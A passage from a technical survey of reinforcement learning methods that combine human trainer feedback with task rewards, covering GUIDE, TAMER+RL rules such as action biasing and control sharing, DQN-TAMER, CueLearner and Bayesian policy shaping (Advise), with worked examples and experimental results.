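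The comparison with continuous Deep TAMER doesn't isolate the effect of adding the task reward either, because that agent both lacked the task reward and used the older style of feedback, with separate positive and negative signals. The value of the simulator is just as uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues show examples of its predictions but report no runs in which the agent trained for the second ten minutes without it.

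Zhang and colleagues treat the hand-made reward as an upper bound because it has no noise or delay, though a perceptive trainer could exceed it by noticing things its designers left out. Still, the comparison shows that a trainer may be unnecessary where experts can write a good dense reward, so human feedback is most useful where nobody knows how to write one.

### Which trainers did well

Trainers in the earlier Mountain Car study had varied widely, and Zhang and colleagues tried to find out why. Before the training sessions, each participant took six short tests:

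| Test | What the participant had to do |
|---|---|
| Eye alignment | Line up a ball with a target across the screen by eye |
| Reflex | Click as soon as the screen changed color |
| Theory of behavior | Watch a ball move in a fixed pattern and predict where it would be a second later |
| Mental rotation | Pick out the shape that could not be rotated to match another |
| Mental fitting | Pick out the piece that fitted another |
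| Spatial mapping | Watch an agent with a narrow view move through a maze, then identify the maze |

People who ranked higher on the tests trained better agents. The 15 highest scorers' agents came closer to the performance of agents trained with the hand-made reward than the full group's agents did. This comparison is fair because Zhang and colleagues chose the 15 by their test scores, not by how their agents performed.

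The size of the effect is unclear because Zhang and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 7.522 (p = 0.001), and a Pearson correlation cannot be greater than 1. They found that mental rotation and mental fitting predicted overall success best, and that reflexes mattered in Hide-and-Seek, where a slow response is more likely to be applied to the wrong action. Six tests and three tasks give 18 pairings, and on average about one would look significant by chance, so the results for single tests are weaker evidence than the result for the overall ranking.

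GUIDE also depended less on having a good trainer. In the two maze tasks, more of the 50 people got their agents to any given success rate with GUIDE than with continuous Deep TAMER. In Bowling, the two methods had similar results.

### How approval can keep an agent from its goal

The main objection to adding the signals is that the best policy for the sum can differ from the best policy for the task reward. For example, approval at every step makes longer routes more valuable. Suppose the trainer with the mistaken preference gives +0.8 for every step of the ten-step route and +0.5 for every step of the six-step one. With β = 1, the ten-step route now totals −2 and the six-step route −3, so the agent takes the longer route.

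Even a trainer who never misjudges a step can cause a worse failure. Suppose an agent can move back and forth between two states, A and B. From B it can also step to the goal, which gives the only task reward, 10, and ends the task. The trainer gives +1 for moving from A to B, because that is progress, +1 for stepping to the goal, and nothing for moving back to A. Let γ = 0.99.

An agent at B can go to the goal and collect 10 + β. It can also go back to A, return to B, and repeat this forever. The moves back earn nothing and the moves to B earn β each, so circling is worth

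0 + γβ + 0 + γ³β + … = βγ / (1 − γ²) ≈ 49.75β.

Circling is worth more than the goal when 49.75β is greater than 10 + β, which happens when β is above about 0.205.

| β | Value of going to the goal | Value of circling | Best choice under the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.1 | 5.0 | Goal |
| 0.2 | 10.2 | 9.9 | Goal |
| 0.3 | 10.3 | 14.9 | Circle |
| 1 | 11 | 49.7 | Circle |

More training does not help. An agent that perfectly learns the sum of feedback and task reward will still go in circles, because it gains reward for making progress and loses none for undoing it. Potential-based conversion is designed to remove this imbalance by turning feedback into differences between the values of states.

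This is the same positive circuits problem, in an agent that also receives a task reward. The task reward discourages looping only if it is large enough compared with the praise the agent can collect by repeating the loop.

Some trainers give mostly negative feedback. In *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* (Li, Gomez and colleagues, 2019), between 75% and 82% of the feedback to TAMER agents in a 30-cell grid world was negative, depending on the discount factor. However, the only trainer was one of the researchers, who kept correcting each agent until it had learned the best route, and ordinary trainers may stop much earlier.

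GUIDE's maze tasks also have some protection against loops. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), which describes a later method built on GUIDE, gives the range of the feedback as −1 to 1. If neither signal is rescaled, the highest feedback only cancels the penalty of −1 per step, so no loop can earn a positive total. Bowling has a fixed number of rolls, so the agent gains nothing by delaying the end. GUIDE's good results are therefore little evidence of how well it would work on tasks that have no time penalty.

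### Reducing the weight or punishing the loop

Setting β = 0.1 solves the problem in the example, but the designer would have to know in advance that 0.1 is low enough. The limit on β depends on the size of the task reward, the generosity of the trainer, the length of the loop and the discount factor. In the same example, the limit is about 2.7 with γ = 0.9 and about 0.02 with γ = 0.999. A very small β also weakens the trainer's help. The feedback can still break ties between actions whose estimates are all zero, but noise in the task reward can easily outweigh it.

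In practice, designers find a weight by trying several. For each TAMER+RL method with a parameter to set, Knox and Stone tried four to six values, all powers of ten. They could do this because they had already trained their feedback models and could reuse them in every run. With a live trainer, each value would require a new training session.

Lowering the discount factor also makes loops less attractive, but the same discount factor applies to both signals when they are added. With γ = 0.9, a task reward 30 steps away counts for about 4% of its value. A discount factor low enough to suit human feedback can therefore make the agent too short-sighted to learn from the task reward.

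The weight can also shrink during training. When Knox and Stone added Ĥ to the task reward, they reduced the weight by 2% after every episode, and this version did better than SARSA(λ) alone in their tests. At that rate, a weight of 1 falls below 0.205 after 79 episodes. But if an agent keeps circling, its weight stays the same until a random move takes it to the goal or a time limit ends the episode. Reducing the weight as time passes, rather than after each episode, would avoid this.

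Even then, the agent has to unlearn the values it has acquired. Suppose β drops from 1 to 0 after the agent has learned that circling is worth 49.7. From then on, only discounting lowers the estimate. With a step size of 1, the agent needs about 80 more trips around the loop before the estimate falls below 10. With a step size of 0.1, it needs about 1,500.

The other reply is that a trainer who sees the agent circling will punish it. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Experiments in socially guided machine learning*, found that people do adjust their feedback as they come to understand how an agent learns. But the punishment has to be strong enough. If the trainer gives −p for each move back to A, circling is worth β(0.99 − p)/0.0199. With β = 1 and p = 0.5, this is still 24.6, more than twice the value of the goal. The agent chooses the goal only if the punishment is more than about 0.77,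 nearly as strong as the praise for moving forward.

Trainers don't reliably do this. In the user studies by Knox and Stone (2014), people trained their agents live, yet their generally positive feedback still caused trouble in tasks that ended at the goal. The trainer also has to be there when the circling starts. If it starts only after a feedback model has replaced the trainer, the model's training data may include no disapproval of the move back.

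Trainers who grade the agent against its usual behavior, as MacGlashan and colleagues propose, might stop the loop without noticing. Their praise for moving from A to B would fade once the agent did it routinely, and the loop would gradually lose its value. This works best with the raw feedback signal, because a feedback model that weights old and new feedback equally would keep predicting some of the early praise long after the trainer had stopped giving it.

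## The view that human feedback should steer actions and leave values alone

Praise can lead an agent in circles, as in the example with states A and B, only if the agent adds up the praise over time. An agent can avoid this by learning its Q-values from the task reward alone and using the trainer's feedback only to choose actions.

Knox and Stone tested two rules of this kind in 2010 and later named them action biasing and control sharing. Both use a feedback model, Ĥ(s,a), that the agent has already learned from a trainer.

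### Two rules for choosing an action

Action biasing adds the predicted feedback to the Q-values at the moment of choice:

a = argmaxₐ [Q(s,a) + β·Ĥ(s,a)].

Control sharing keeps human feedback separate from the agent's learned values. With probability min(β,1), the agent takes the action with the highest predicted feedback, as a TAMER agent would. Otherwise it chooses as if it had no trainer.

With SARSA, one step looks like this, where ε is the probability of a random move:

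```
choose(s), action biasing:
    with probability ε:         a random action
    otherwise:                  the action with the highest Q(s,a) + β·Ĥ(s,a)

choose(s), control sharing:
    with probability min(β,1):  the action with the highest Ĥ(s,a)
    otherwise:
        with probability ε:     a random action
        otherwise:              the action with the highest Q(s,a)

one step:
    take action a in state s; observe task reward r and next state s′
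    a′ ← choose(s′)
    Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ·Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

after each episode:
    β ← 0.98·β
```

Predicted feedback affects which action the agent chooses, but the update to Q uses only the task reward. The last line is the annealing schedule that Knox and Stone used both for these rules and for added feedback.

The trainer who prefers a ten-step route (left) to a six-step route (right) shows how the balance shifts. Suppose the agent already has accurate Q-values of −10 and −6, the predicted feedback is +0.8 and +0.5, and β starts at 20:

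| | Score for left | Score for right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, β = 20 | −10 + 16 = 6 | −6 + 10 = 4 | Left |
| After 50 episodes, β ≈ 7.3 | −10 + 5.8 = −4.2 | −6 + 3.6 = −2.4 | Right |

The agent follows the trainer's preference as long as 0.3β is greater than 4, or until β drops below about 13.3, which happens after 21 episodes.

Under action biasing, the agent chooses an action with a lower Q-value only if the drop is smaller than β times the difference in predicted feedback. In the 2012 experiments by Knox and Stone, predictions mostly lay between −2 and 2, so if the Q-values are accurate, no single choice can reduce expected return by more than about 4β. Control sharing has no such limit, because it controls only how often the agent follows the trainer, however bad the trainer's choice may be. It can also switch abruptly between two policies, and Knox and Stone warn that this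 may make the agent's behavior too erratic for a live trainer to judge clearly.

Control sharing uses only the ranking of actions in Ĥ, so the designer does not have to match the scale of the feedback to that of the task reward. For action biasing, the right β depends on both scales. In Mountain Car, a β of about 100 was near the upper end of the range that worked. With predictions between −2 and 2, this β can shift the comparison between two actions by 400. The return for a whole episode under a good policy is only about −100, so the agent begins as little more than a TAMER agent.

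### Guidance without a new objective

Knox and Stone describe Ĥ as providing "guidance but not an objective". Only the task reward defines the best behavior. Designers usually add feedback to the reward so that the agent explores promising actions sooner, but the extra reward changes exploration only by changing the agent's value estimates. Action biasing and control sharing change exploration directly, so the agent can still learn accurate values from its experience.

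Action biasing removes the loop between A and B. Under the task reward, stepping from B to the goal is worth 10, and going back to A first is worth 0.99² × 10 ≈ 9.8. The trainer's praise raises the first score to 10 + β and leaves the second at 9.8, so the agent goes to the goal for any positive β, however large.

A trainer who prefers the move back to A can still cause a loop if β is large enough. In that case, β should shrink after every step rather than every episode, as with added feedback.

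The survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the recognition that human feedback is not an MDP reward as the central theoretical contribution of work on human shaping. In practice, many researchers still treat feedback as a reward. According to *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026), most methods that use brain signals to detect a person's reaction to errors supplement or replace a sparse reward with the result.

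Neither rule requires the advice to come from a person. Action biasing, with Ĥ as the heuristic, chooses actions in the same way as the algorithm that *Heuristically Accelerated Q–Learning* (Bianchi, Ribeiro and Costa, 2004) introduced. Control sharing is equivalent to an exploration strategy from *Probabilistic Policy Reuse in a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Fernández and Veloso, 2006), in which an agent learning a new task sometimes follows its new policy, sometimes acts at random, and sometimes follows a policy it learned for a similar task. Later authors use other names. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025), for example, uses "decision biasing" for methods in which advice directly affects the policy's output.

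### When the agent still finds the best policy

Even with the reward unchanged, the agent is guaranteed to learn the best policy only if the trainer's influence fades to zero and the agent keeps trying every action.

Q-learning shows why both conditions matter. When it stores a separate value for every state and action, its estimates converge to Q\* as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. The trainer can therefore influence which actions the agent tries most often without changing the values it eventually learns. But if β stays at 20, the agent in the route example goes left forever, even with perfect Q-values. Knox and Stone therefore required Ĥ's influence to fade over time or with repeated visits to similar states. In 2010 they did this by annealing β, and in 2012 they added a module that raises and lowers β according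 to where the trainer has recently given feedback.

For SARSA to converge to Q\*, the agent must also gradually stop making random moves, because SARSA's values describe what the agent actually does. It must do this slowly enough that it still tries every action infinitely often. *Heuristically accelerated reinforcement learning* (Bianchi, Ribeiro and Costa, 2012) presents a convergence result and an upper bound on the error in the values for the wider class of methods that use a heuristic to choose actions. Guarantees for tables of values do not generally apply to neural networks.

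While the bias lasts, SARSA and Q-learning can lead the agent to act differently. Suppose the agent is in a state u, one step before the choice between left and right. It can either enter the next state, where it makes that choice, or take another route that reaches the goal in nine steps, and the trainer has no preference between the two. If the agent enters the next state, the bias makes it go left, for a total of eleven steps. SARSA learns a value of −11 for that move, so the agent takes the nine-step route. Q-learning learns a value of −7, because its estimate is based on going right, so the agent enters the next state, goes left and takes eleven steps.

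Once β is low enough for the agent to go right, Q-learning's estimate is correct and SARSA's is out of date. The SARSA agent can correct its estimate only by entering the next state, which it now does only at random. With 10% random moves and a step size of 0.1, the correction takes seven such moves, or about 140 visits to u. Knox and Stone's agents used SARSA(λ), so the values they learned early on were for behavior that partly followed the trainer.

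### Actions that the agent never tries

In practice, steering can fail because the agent neglects an action that the trainer dislikes. In the route example, the trainer's influence ends when β reaches zero, but the agent may keep going left because it still has its poor initial estimate of the value of going right.

The agent then corrects itself about as slowly as one that settled on left without a trainer, and it never corrects itself if it makes no random moves. Control sharing can make the problem worse at the start, because an agent with β of 1 or more follows Ĥ at every step and so makes no random moves.

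High initial values encourage the agent to try neglected actions, but they also counteract the trainer's guidance. In Mountain Car, every step gives a reward of −1, so if all Q-values start at zero, they can only fall. Knox and Stone noticed that the estimates for the actions the trainer recommended fell first, which made the avoided actions look better. The agent then had to try those actions to find out that they were overvalued.

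When Knox and Stone started the Q-values at about −120 instead, following good advice raised the estimates for the recommended actions. Nearly all their combined methods did better with these lower starting values, although SARSA(λ) alone did better when its values started at zero. Low initial values make it easier for the agent to keep following advice, whether the advice is good or bad.

Letting human influence fade would defeat its purpose when a designer wants an agent to keep avoiding an action. For example, in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) describe a method in which a person blocks catastrophic actions and a classifier learns to block similar ones. They regard this as TAMER+RL without positive feedback.

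### DQN-TAMER

Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, applied action biasing to deep learning. One neural network estimates Q-values from the task reward, using a deep Q-network (DQN), which is a form of Q-learning that trains on stored experience. A second network learns Ĥ from the trainer's feedback, as in Deep TAMER. Each has one hidden layer of 100 units. The agent combines their outputs only when it chooses an action:

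a = argmaxₐ [α_q Q(s,a) + α_h Ĥ(s,a)].

Both weights start at 1. After every step, the agent multiplies α_h by 0.9999, which halves it about every 6,900 steps. The probability of a random move falls from 30% to 10% over the first 200 steps and then stays there, so the agent keeps trying actions that Ĥ ranks low.

Arakawa and colleagues tested the method with simulated trainers on two tasks:

| | Maze | Taxi |
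|---|---|---|
| Grid | 8 by 8, with the goal five steps away at the start | 5 by 5 |
| Goal | Reach a fixed cell | Pick up a passenger and drop them at the right place |
| Task reward | −0.01 per step, +1 at the goal | −1 per step, +20 for a correct drop, −10 for a wrong pickup or drop |
| Trainer's feedback | +1 for moving closer to the goal, otherwise −1 | The same, measured to the passenger and then to the destination |

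Distance is measured as the number of horizontal and vertical moves, ignoring walls, so the trainer may punish the first step of a necessary detour and praise the agent for stepping back.

The feedback came immediately in 30% of cases, one step late in 60% and two steps late in 10%. The agent had no access to these percentages and treated the three delays as equally likely. Arakawa and colleagues also varied how often the trainer gave feedback, and in some tests the trainer stopped after 30 episodes. They averaged results over 30 runs, leaving out extreme values.

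In Maze, adding feedback to the task reward worked better than DQN alone when the feedback was not delayed. Delay removed this advantage because the agent credited feedback to the wrong actions. Less frequent feedback slowed all the methods that used it; Deep TAMER did particularly badly, and DQN-TAMER was the least affected. When the trainer stopped after 30 episodes, DQN-TAMER outperformed the other three methods in both tasks, including a version of Maze in which the agent saw only the eight cells around it.

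Part of this advantage may come from how long the trainer's influence lasts. In Maze, ignoring discounting, a wrong step and the step back reduce the return by only 0.02, while a perfectly trained Ĥ is 2 higher for a good move than for a bad one. Accurate Q-values would therefore outweigh Ĥ only once α_h fell below 0.01, after about 46,000 steps. In Taxi, the same detour reduces the return by 2, so accurate Q-values could outweigh Ĥ almost immediately. The same annealing schedule can thus let the trainer's feedback dominate for very different lengths of time. Still, Deep TAMER also kept its feedback model after the trainer left, and DQN-TAMER did better, which suggests that the task reward contributed something.

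*Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) calls the gains slight and expresses doubt that distance-based feedback represents human feedback, which tends to be positive and to change as the agent learns.

Arakawa and colleagues also trained a small car robot to get through a physical maze, using a person's facial expressions as feedback. A neural network classified the expressions from camera images. A happy face counted as +1, and anger, contempt, disgust, fear or sadness counted as −1. The classifier confused positive and negative expressions about 15% of the time, but the robot still learned to navigate the maze.

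Random errors at this rate weaken the average signal but don't change its sign. If 15% of the signals are reversed, an action that deserves +1 receives 0.85 − 0.15 = +0.7 on average, and one that deserves −1 receives −0.7. With enough feedback, Ĥ still ranks the actions correctly. Consistent errors, such as mistaking concentration for anger, would be harder to overcome. Arakawa and colleagues report no comparison with another method for the robot, so the demonstration shows that the system can work but not how much the facial expressions helped.

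### CueLearner: a guide that changes the agent's actions

In DQN-TAMER, the feedback model only scores the available actions. *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) trains a model that changes the agent's proposed action. The human trainer gives relative feedback, such as "more to the left", instead of calling an action good or bad.

The trainer first labels random actions, and a neural network φ learns to predict the correction for any state and action. When the task-reward learner later proposes an action, the network adjusts it repeatedly,

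aₖ₊₁ = aₖ + φ(s,aₖ),

until the changes become small or it reaches a limit. The agent takes the adjusted action and stores the result. It then learns from the stored task rewards with double DQN, an off-policy method. Schiavi and colleagues used the guide only in every second episode and switched it off after a fixed number of episodes. This gave the agent regular chances to explore by itself and ended the guide's influence completely.

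Schiavi and colleagues tested the method on a simulated billiards game and a simulated four-legged robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Programs supplied the labels, and the researchers averaged the results over five runs.

| | Billiards | Robot navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 1 for a shot that pockets a ball | +10 at the goal, −10 for a collision |
| Task reward alone | Learned, but more slowly | Ineffective |
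| Relative labels needed | 500 to 1,000, for about a third fewer training steps | 350 to 500 |
| Good/bad labels for the same benefit | Five times as many | Almost ten times as many |
| Demonstrations | Similar or slightly worse results with the same number | Only 50 to 100 needed |

Good/bad labels were probably needed in such large numbers because most carried little information. In billiards, Schiavi and colleagues counted a shot as good if it was within 5 degrees of the correct direction. If the shots are random and only one direction is correct, about one in 36 gets a positive label. A negative label rules out one direction but does not show where the correct one is.

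In the navigation task, heading toward the goal worked about as well as guidance from demonstrations, so useful advice there could be very simple. In a final test, the researchers themselves gave 500 labels in under 40 minutes. The robot trained in simulation and then crossed real obstacle courses with few collisions.

Other recent work lets human input affect the value estimates. In *ReF-HIL* (2026), a person takes control of a robot for short periods, and a score learned from the person's actions shapes the critic, which estimates the values.

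Schiavi and colleagues also tried keeping the guide on after training, so that it corrected the finished policy's actions without changing the policy. When they rotated the robot's distance sensor by 15 degrees, its success rate fell from 93% to 72%, and a guide trained on 500 labels raised it to 82%. In a very different environment with narrow corridors and doorways, using the guide to change the robot's direction by up to 180 degrees lowered success from 68% to 61% and raised collisions from 4% to 21%. A route-planning program with the same 180-degree limit raised success to 93%, so the guide failed because it had not learned the right corrections.

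## The view that human feedback is evidence about which action is right

Under action biasing or control sharing, a designer has to choose how much the trainer's feedback counts and how quickly its influence fades. In *Policy Shaping*, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013) proposed calculating the weight of the feedback from the trainer's reliability, without a schedule for fading it out. Their algorithm, Advise, treats each piece of feedback as a label that calls an action right or wrong. It uses the labels to estimate the probability that the action is the best one, then combines this with the probability the agent derives from the task reward.

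### From labels to odds

Advise assumes that the trainer knows the best action in each state but that some labels come out wrong, as when a finger slips. C is the probability that a label is correct. Suppose an action has received u "right" labels and v "wrong" ones. If it is the best action, labels like these have a probability proportional to Cᵘ(1−C)ᵛ. If it is not, the probability is proportional to (1−C)ᵘCᵛ. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the labels are the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio of these two probabilities. If the odds start out even, the result is

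Cᵘ(1−C)ᵛ / [(1−C)ᵘCᵛ] = (C/(1−C))^Δ,

where Δ = u − v is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones. With C = 0.8, each net label multiplies the odds by 4, so Δ = 2 gives odds of 16 to 1. With C = 0.5 the labels are coin flips, and the odds stay even however many there are.

Griffith and colleagues also assume that the trainer has only one best action in mind for each state. A "right" label for one action then counts against all the others, and the feedback policy becomes

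π_F(s,a) ∝ C^Δ(s,a) · (1−C)^(Σ Δ(s,j)),

where the sum runs over every action j other than a. In a state with four actions and C = 0.8, a single "right" label gives the labelled action a probability of 57% and each of the others 14%. A single "wrong" label leaves the labelled action with 8% and gives each of the others 31%.

### Combining the labels with the task reward

The agent also needs a probability that each action is best according to the task reward. Griffith and colleagues used Bayesian Q-learning, which stores a normal distribution for each Q-value instead of a single estimate. The agent draws a random value from each action's distribution many times and counts how often each action comes out highest. These shares form a second policy, π_R, and the agent multiplies the two:

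π(s,a) ∝ π_R(s,a) · π_F(s,a).

Suppose that in a state with two actions, the labels favor the first by 16 to 1 and the agent's experience favors the second by 9 to 1. The products are 16 × 1 for the first action and 1 × 9 for the second, so the agent takes the first with probability 16/25, or 64%. If more experience raises the second action's value-based odds to 99 to 1, that probability drops to 16/115, or about 14%. The trainer's influence fades without an annealing schedule, because the label odds stay at 16 to 1 while the value-based odds grow.

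The odds in favor of the better action grow at a rate that depends on how the agent measures its uncertainty. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) extended Advise with a rule that sets the standard deviation of a Q-value to σ/√N after N visits. If one action is better than another by a fifth of σ and the agent's estimates are accurate, the odds in favor of the better one are about 5 to 1 after 50 tries of each action, about 43 to 1 after 200, and over 30,000 to 1 after 800.

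The softmax rule, a common alternative described in Najar and Chetouani's survey, behaves differently because it makes the probability of an action proportional to e^Q(s,a). The odds between two actions are then e raised to the difference in their Q-values. Perfect Q-values of −10 for the ten-step route and −6 for the six-step route give odds of e⁴, or about 55 to 1, in favor of the shorter one. Three net labels for the longer route at C = 0.8 give odds of 64 to 1 the other way, so they would outweigh even perfect Q-values forever. The designer could prevent this by sharpening the softmax over time, but that would require another schedule.

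Multiplying the two policies is the correct way to combine them only if they rest on separate evidence. If trainers watch the score before they judge, as the Bowling trainers seem to have done, their feedback partly repeats information the agent already gets from the task reward, and multiplying the policies counts that information twice.

### Ten labels, one mistake

The same problem arises within the labels. Suppose the trainer who mistakenly prefers the ten-step route labels it "right" ten times. With C = 0.8, the odds in the route's favor are 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. This calculation assumes that each label has an independent 20% chance of being wrong. But this trainer made one mistake and repeated it, so the ten labels together deserve little more weight than the first one alone.

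The value-based odds could in principle exceed a million to one, but only if the agent tries the shorter route often, and the labels make it less likely to do so. Under the rule of Erskine and colleagues, if σ equals the gap between the two Q-values and the agent has tried the shorter route four times, the value-based odds in favor of that route cannot exceed about 43 to 1, however often the agent takes the longer one. The agent would then choose the shorter route about once in 24,000 visits, compared with once in twenty for the SARSA agent in the original example.

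A lower C would limit the damage. With C = 0.6, the same ten labels give odds of only 58 to 1. But C would then be too low in states where the trainer is right, and correct labels there would count for less than they should.

Griffith and colleagues note that if C is not 0.5 and the trainer keeps giving feedback, the labels alone will eventually be enough to identify the best action. As with the misread facial expressions in the DQN-TAMER demonstration, this holds only when the errors are random rather than consistent.

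In the reviews published by NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer raised the related objection that skilled trainers are inconsistent on purpose. To teach a rat to pull a chain, a trainer first rewards it for approaching the chain, then only for touching it, and then only for pulling it. Griffith and colleagues replied that the early labels would guide exploration and that the agent's learned values should take over once the trainer stopped giving them. However, Advise never discards a label, so the early praise keeps its full weight until the value-based odds outgrow it or the trainer cancels it with "wrong" labels.

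### The Pac-Man and Frogger experiments

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of two arcade games. In Pac-Man, the agent had to eat two food pellets on a 5-by-5 grid without being caught by a ghost. In Frogger, it had to cross a 4-by-4 grid with two moving cars and two water hazards. The agent gained 500 points for success, lost 500 for failure, and lost 1 for every step.

The trainer was a program that used a person's prewritten list of the best action in every state. Where several actions were equally good, Griffith and colleagues subtracted 10 points from the reward for all but one of them, so the assumption of a single best action was true by design. They then varied how often the trainer gave a label and how often the label was correct.

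The experiments compared Advise with action biasing, control sharing and feedback added to the task reward, all built on Bayesian Q-learning. The scores below measure cumulative reward over 300 episodes, averaged over 500 runs. A score of zero means no improvement on Bayesian Q-learning without a trainer, and higher is better.

| Trainer | Game | Advise | Action biasing | Control sharing | Added feedback |
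|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels every action, always correct | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Labels 10% of actions, always correct | Pac-Man | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Labels half of actions, 80% correct | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 |
| | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Labels every action, 55% correct | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 |
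| | Frogger | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0.00 |

Advise had the highest score in six of the eight tests and never did noticeably worse than learning without a trainer. The other methods hurt performance most when the labels were barely better than chance. The drop was largest for control sharing, which sets no limit on how bad a choice the agent will copy from the trainer.

The comparison favors Advise when the feedback is imperfect, because Advise was given the true value of C while the other methods kept the settings that worked best with perfect feedback. When Griffith and colleagues tried other settings for action biasing, treating each label as a large reward helped when 80% of the labels were correct but did serious harm in Pac-Man when only 55% were, and no single setting suited both levels of accuracy. The fairest test is therefore the one with perfect feedback, for which they had tuned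 every method, and Advise clearly did best in both games.

Adding feedback to the task reward also produced the loops described earlier. In Frogger, the agent could get stuck in them whenever a label was worth more than 1 point, so Griffith and colleagues had to keep the value at 1. In Pac-Man, the agent moved back and forth between two neighboring cells until the ghost came close.

In a larger version of Frogger, with four cars on a 6-by-6 grid and 33,360 states, Advise still beat Bayesian Q-learning alone. The other three methods had almost no effect because their settings made the trainer's influence fade too soon for a task that takes much longer to learn. C did not need changing because it depends on the trainer, not the size of the task. But Advise stores labels separately for each state and does not apply them to similar states. In this test it relied on a trainer that labelled half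 of all actions over 50,000 episodes, which no person would do.

Griffith and colleagues also tested what happens when Advise has the wrong value of C. The trainer labelled half of the actions and was right 80% of the time, and they set C to 55%, 80% or 100%. Setting C to 55% removed nearly all the benefit, because each label then changes the odds by a factor of only about 1.2. Setting C to 100% made the agent learn faster than the correct value did.

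This last result does not show that overestimating C is safe. The trainer's errors were random and its labels plentiful, so the agent could soon tell from the count for each action whether that action was right, and extra confidence made it act on the count sooner. The test did not include a trainer who repeats the same mistake. Griffith and colleagues warn that too high a value can lead to a poor policy, especially when feedback is rare. They still recommend the closest overestimate of C, but in a shorter version of the paper they recommend a value as close to the truth as possible.

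### Estimating how reliable the trainer is

The labels contain information about C. An action with two "right" labels and no "wrong" ones has the same Δ as an action with twelve "right" and ten "wrong", so Advise gives both actions odds of 16 to 1 of being right at C = 0.8. But a trainer whose labels for the same action are split almost evenly is unlikely to be right 80% of the time.

Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, estimate C while the agent learns. For each action, the agent first uses its own policy and the labels to calculate P, the probability that the action is the best one. It then estimates the share of correct labels as

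C = [P·h⁺ + (1−P)·h⁻] / (h⁺ + h⁻),

where h⁺ and h⁻ are the numbers of "right" and "wrong" labels. The agent repeats both steps, because a new C changes P. If it is certain that an action is the best one and the trainer has given it six "right" labels and four "wrong" ones, the estimate is 0.6. The agent averages these estimates over the states it visits, giving more weight to those with many labels and large Q-values.

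With several trainers, the agent estimates C separately for each one and multiplies their feedback policies together. A trainer with C = 0.2 is as useful as one with C = 0.8, because the agent learns to treat that trainer's positive labels as negative and negative labels as positive.

Yamagata and colleagues tested this in Pac-Man with eight simulated trainers whose accuracy ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. Each trainer labelled about a fifth of the actions. The estimates of C converged to the true values, and the agent did better than both plain Q-learning and a version that assumed C = 0.8 for everyone. In tests with one trainer at a time, they found that using the wrong fixed value had a "severe impact" on performance.

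Estimating C protects the agent better against an unreliable trainer than against a reliable one with a mistaken belief. If a trainer is right in 95 states out of 100 and always wrong in the other five, the estimate of C will be close to 0.95, and the agent will trust the trainer too much in those five states. At C = 0.95, the agent treats ten repeats of the same label as evidence of about six trillion to one that the label is correct. Yamagata and colleagues suggest estimating C separately for groups of states, which could reveal that a trainer is unreliable only in certain situations.

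Erskine and colleagues keep a full probability distribution for each trainer's reliability, so an agent with few labels remains unsure how reliable the trainer is. After each episode, the agent requests labels only for the actions whose correctness is most uncertain, given the earlier labels and the task reward. With simulated trainers, agents that requested labels this way learned faster in most tasks. They also outperformed the baselines at controlling blood glucose in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. Erskine and colleagues describe these results as preliminary.

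### From label counts to neural networks

Counting labels for each state is impractical when an agent rarely sees the same state twice, as with camera images. Such an agent needs a feedback model that generalizes to new states. *Influencing Reinforcement Learning through Natural Language Guidance* (2021) derives the feedback policy from advice in ordinary language, partly because one sentence can apply to many states. *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language* (2017) also replaces labels with language, and it multiplies the two policies as Advise does. *Directed Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (2018) applies policy shaping to policy-gradient methods, and a person defines the advisory policy.

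Several recent methods average the two policies instead of multiplying them. In *Uncertainty-Aware LLM-Guided Policy Shaping for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Bhatta, Dangol and colleagues (2026) replace the human trainer with BERT, a language model that they trained on routes from a planning program. The agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid. At each step, BERT reads a description of the state eight times with random parts of its network switched off, and the agent averages the suggestions. It then calculates

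π = (1 − H)·π_LLM + H·π_agent,

where π_LLM is the averaged advice and H measures its uncertainty, from 0 when BERT clearly prefers one action to 1 when it has no preference. The agent learns its own policy with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method. The table gives the share of 1,000 training episodes in which it reached the goal:

| Agent | 4-by-4 grid | 8-by-8 grid |
|---|---|---|
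| PPO alone | 5.9% | 0% |
| Advice that fades on a fixed schedule | 74.9% | 0.1% |
| Advice without the repeated readings | 94.0% | 72.3% |
| Advice weighted by its uncertainty | 99.9% | 99.7% |

These figures reflect the quality of the advice more than they reflect learning. The best agent failed only once in 1,000 episodes on the smaller grid. PPO updated its policy only every 50 episodes, so the agent must have succeeded almost from the start by following BERT. After training, BERT chose the planner's action 99% of the time, so it was a far better adviser than most people would be. Bhatta and colleagues also used a single random seed. The 0.1% is hard to explain, since that agent began under the language model's full control and should have succeeded in some early episodes.

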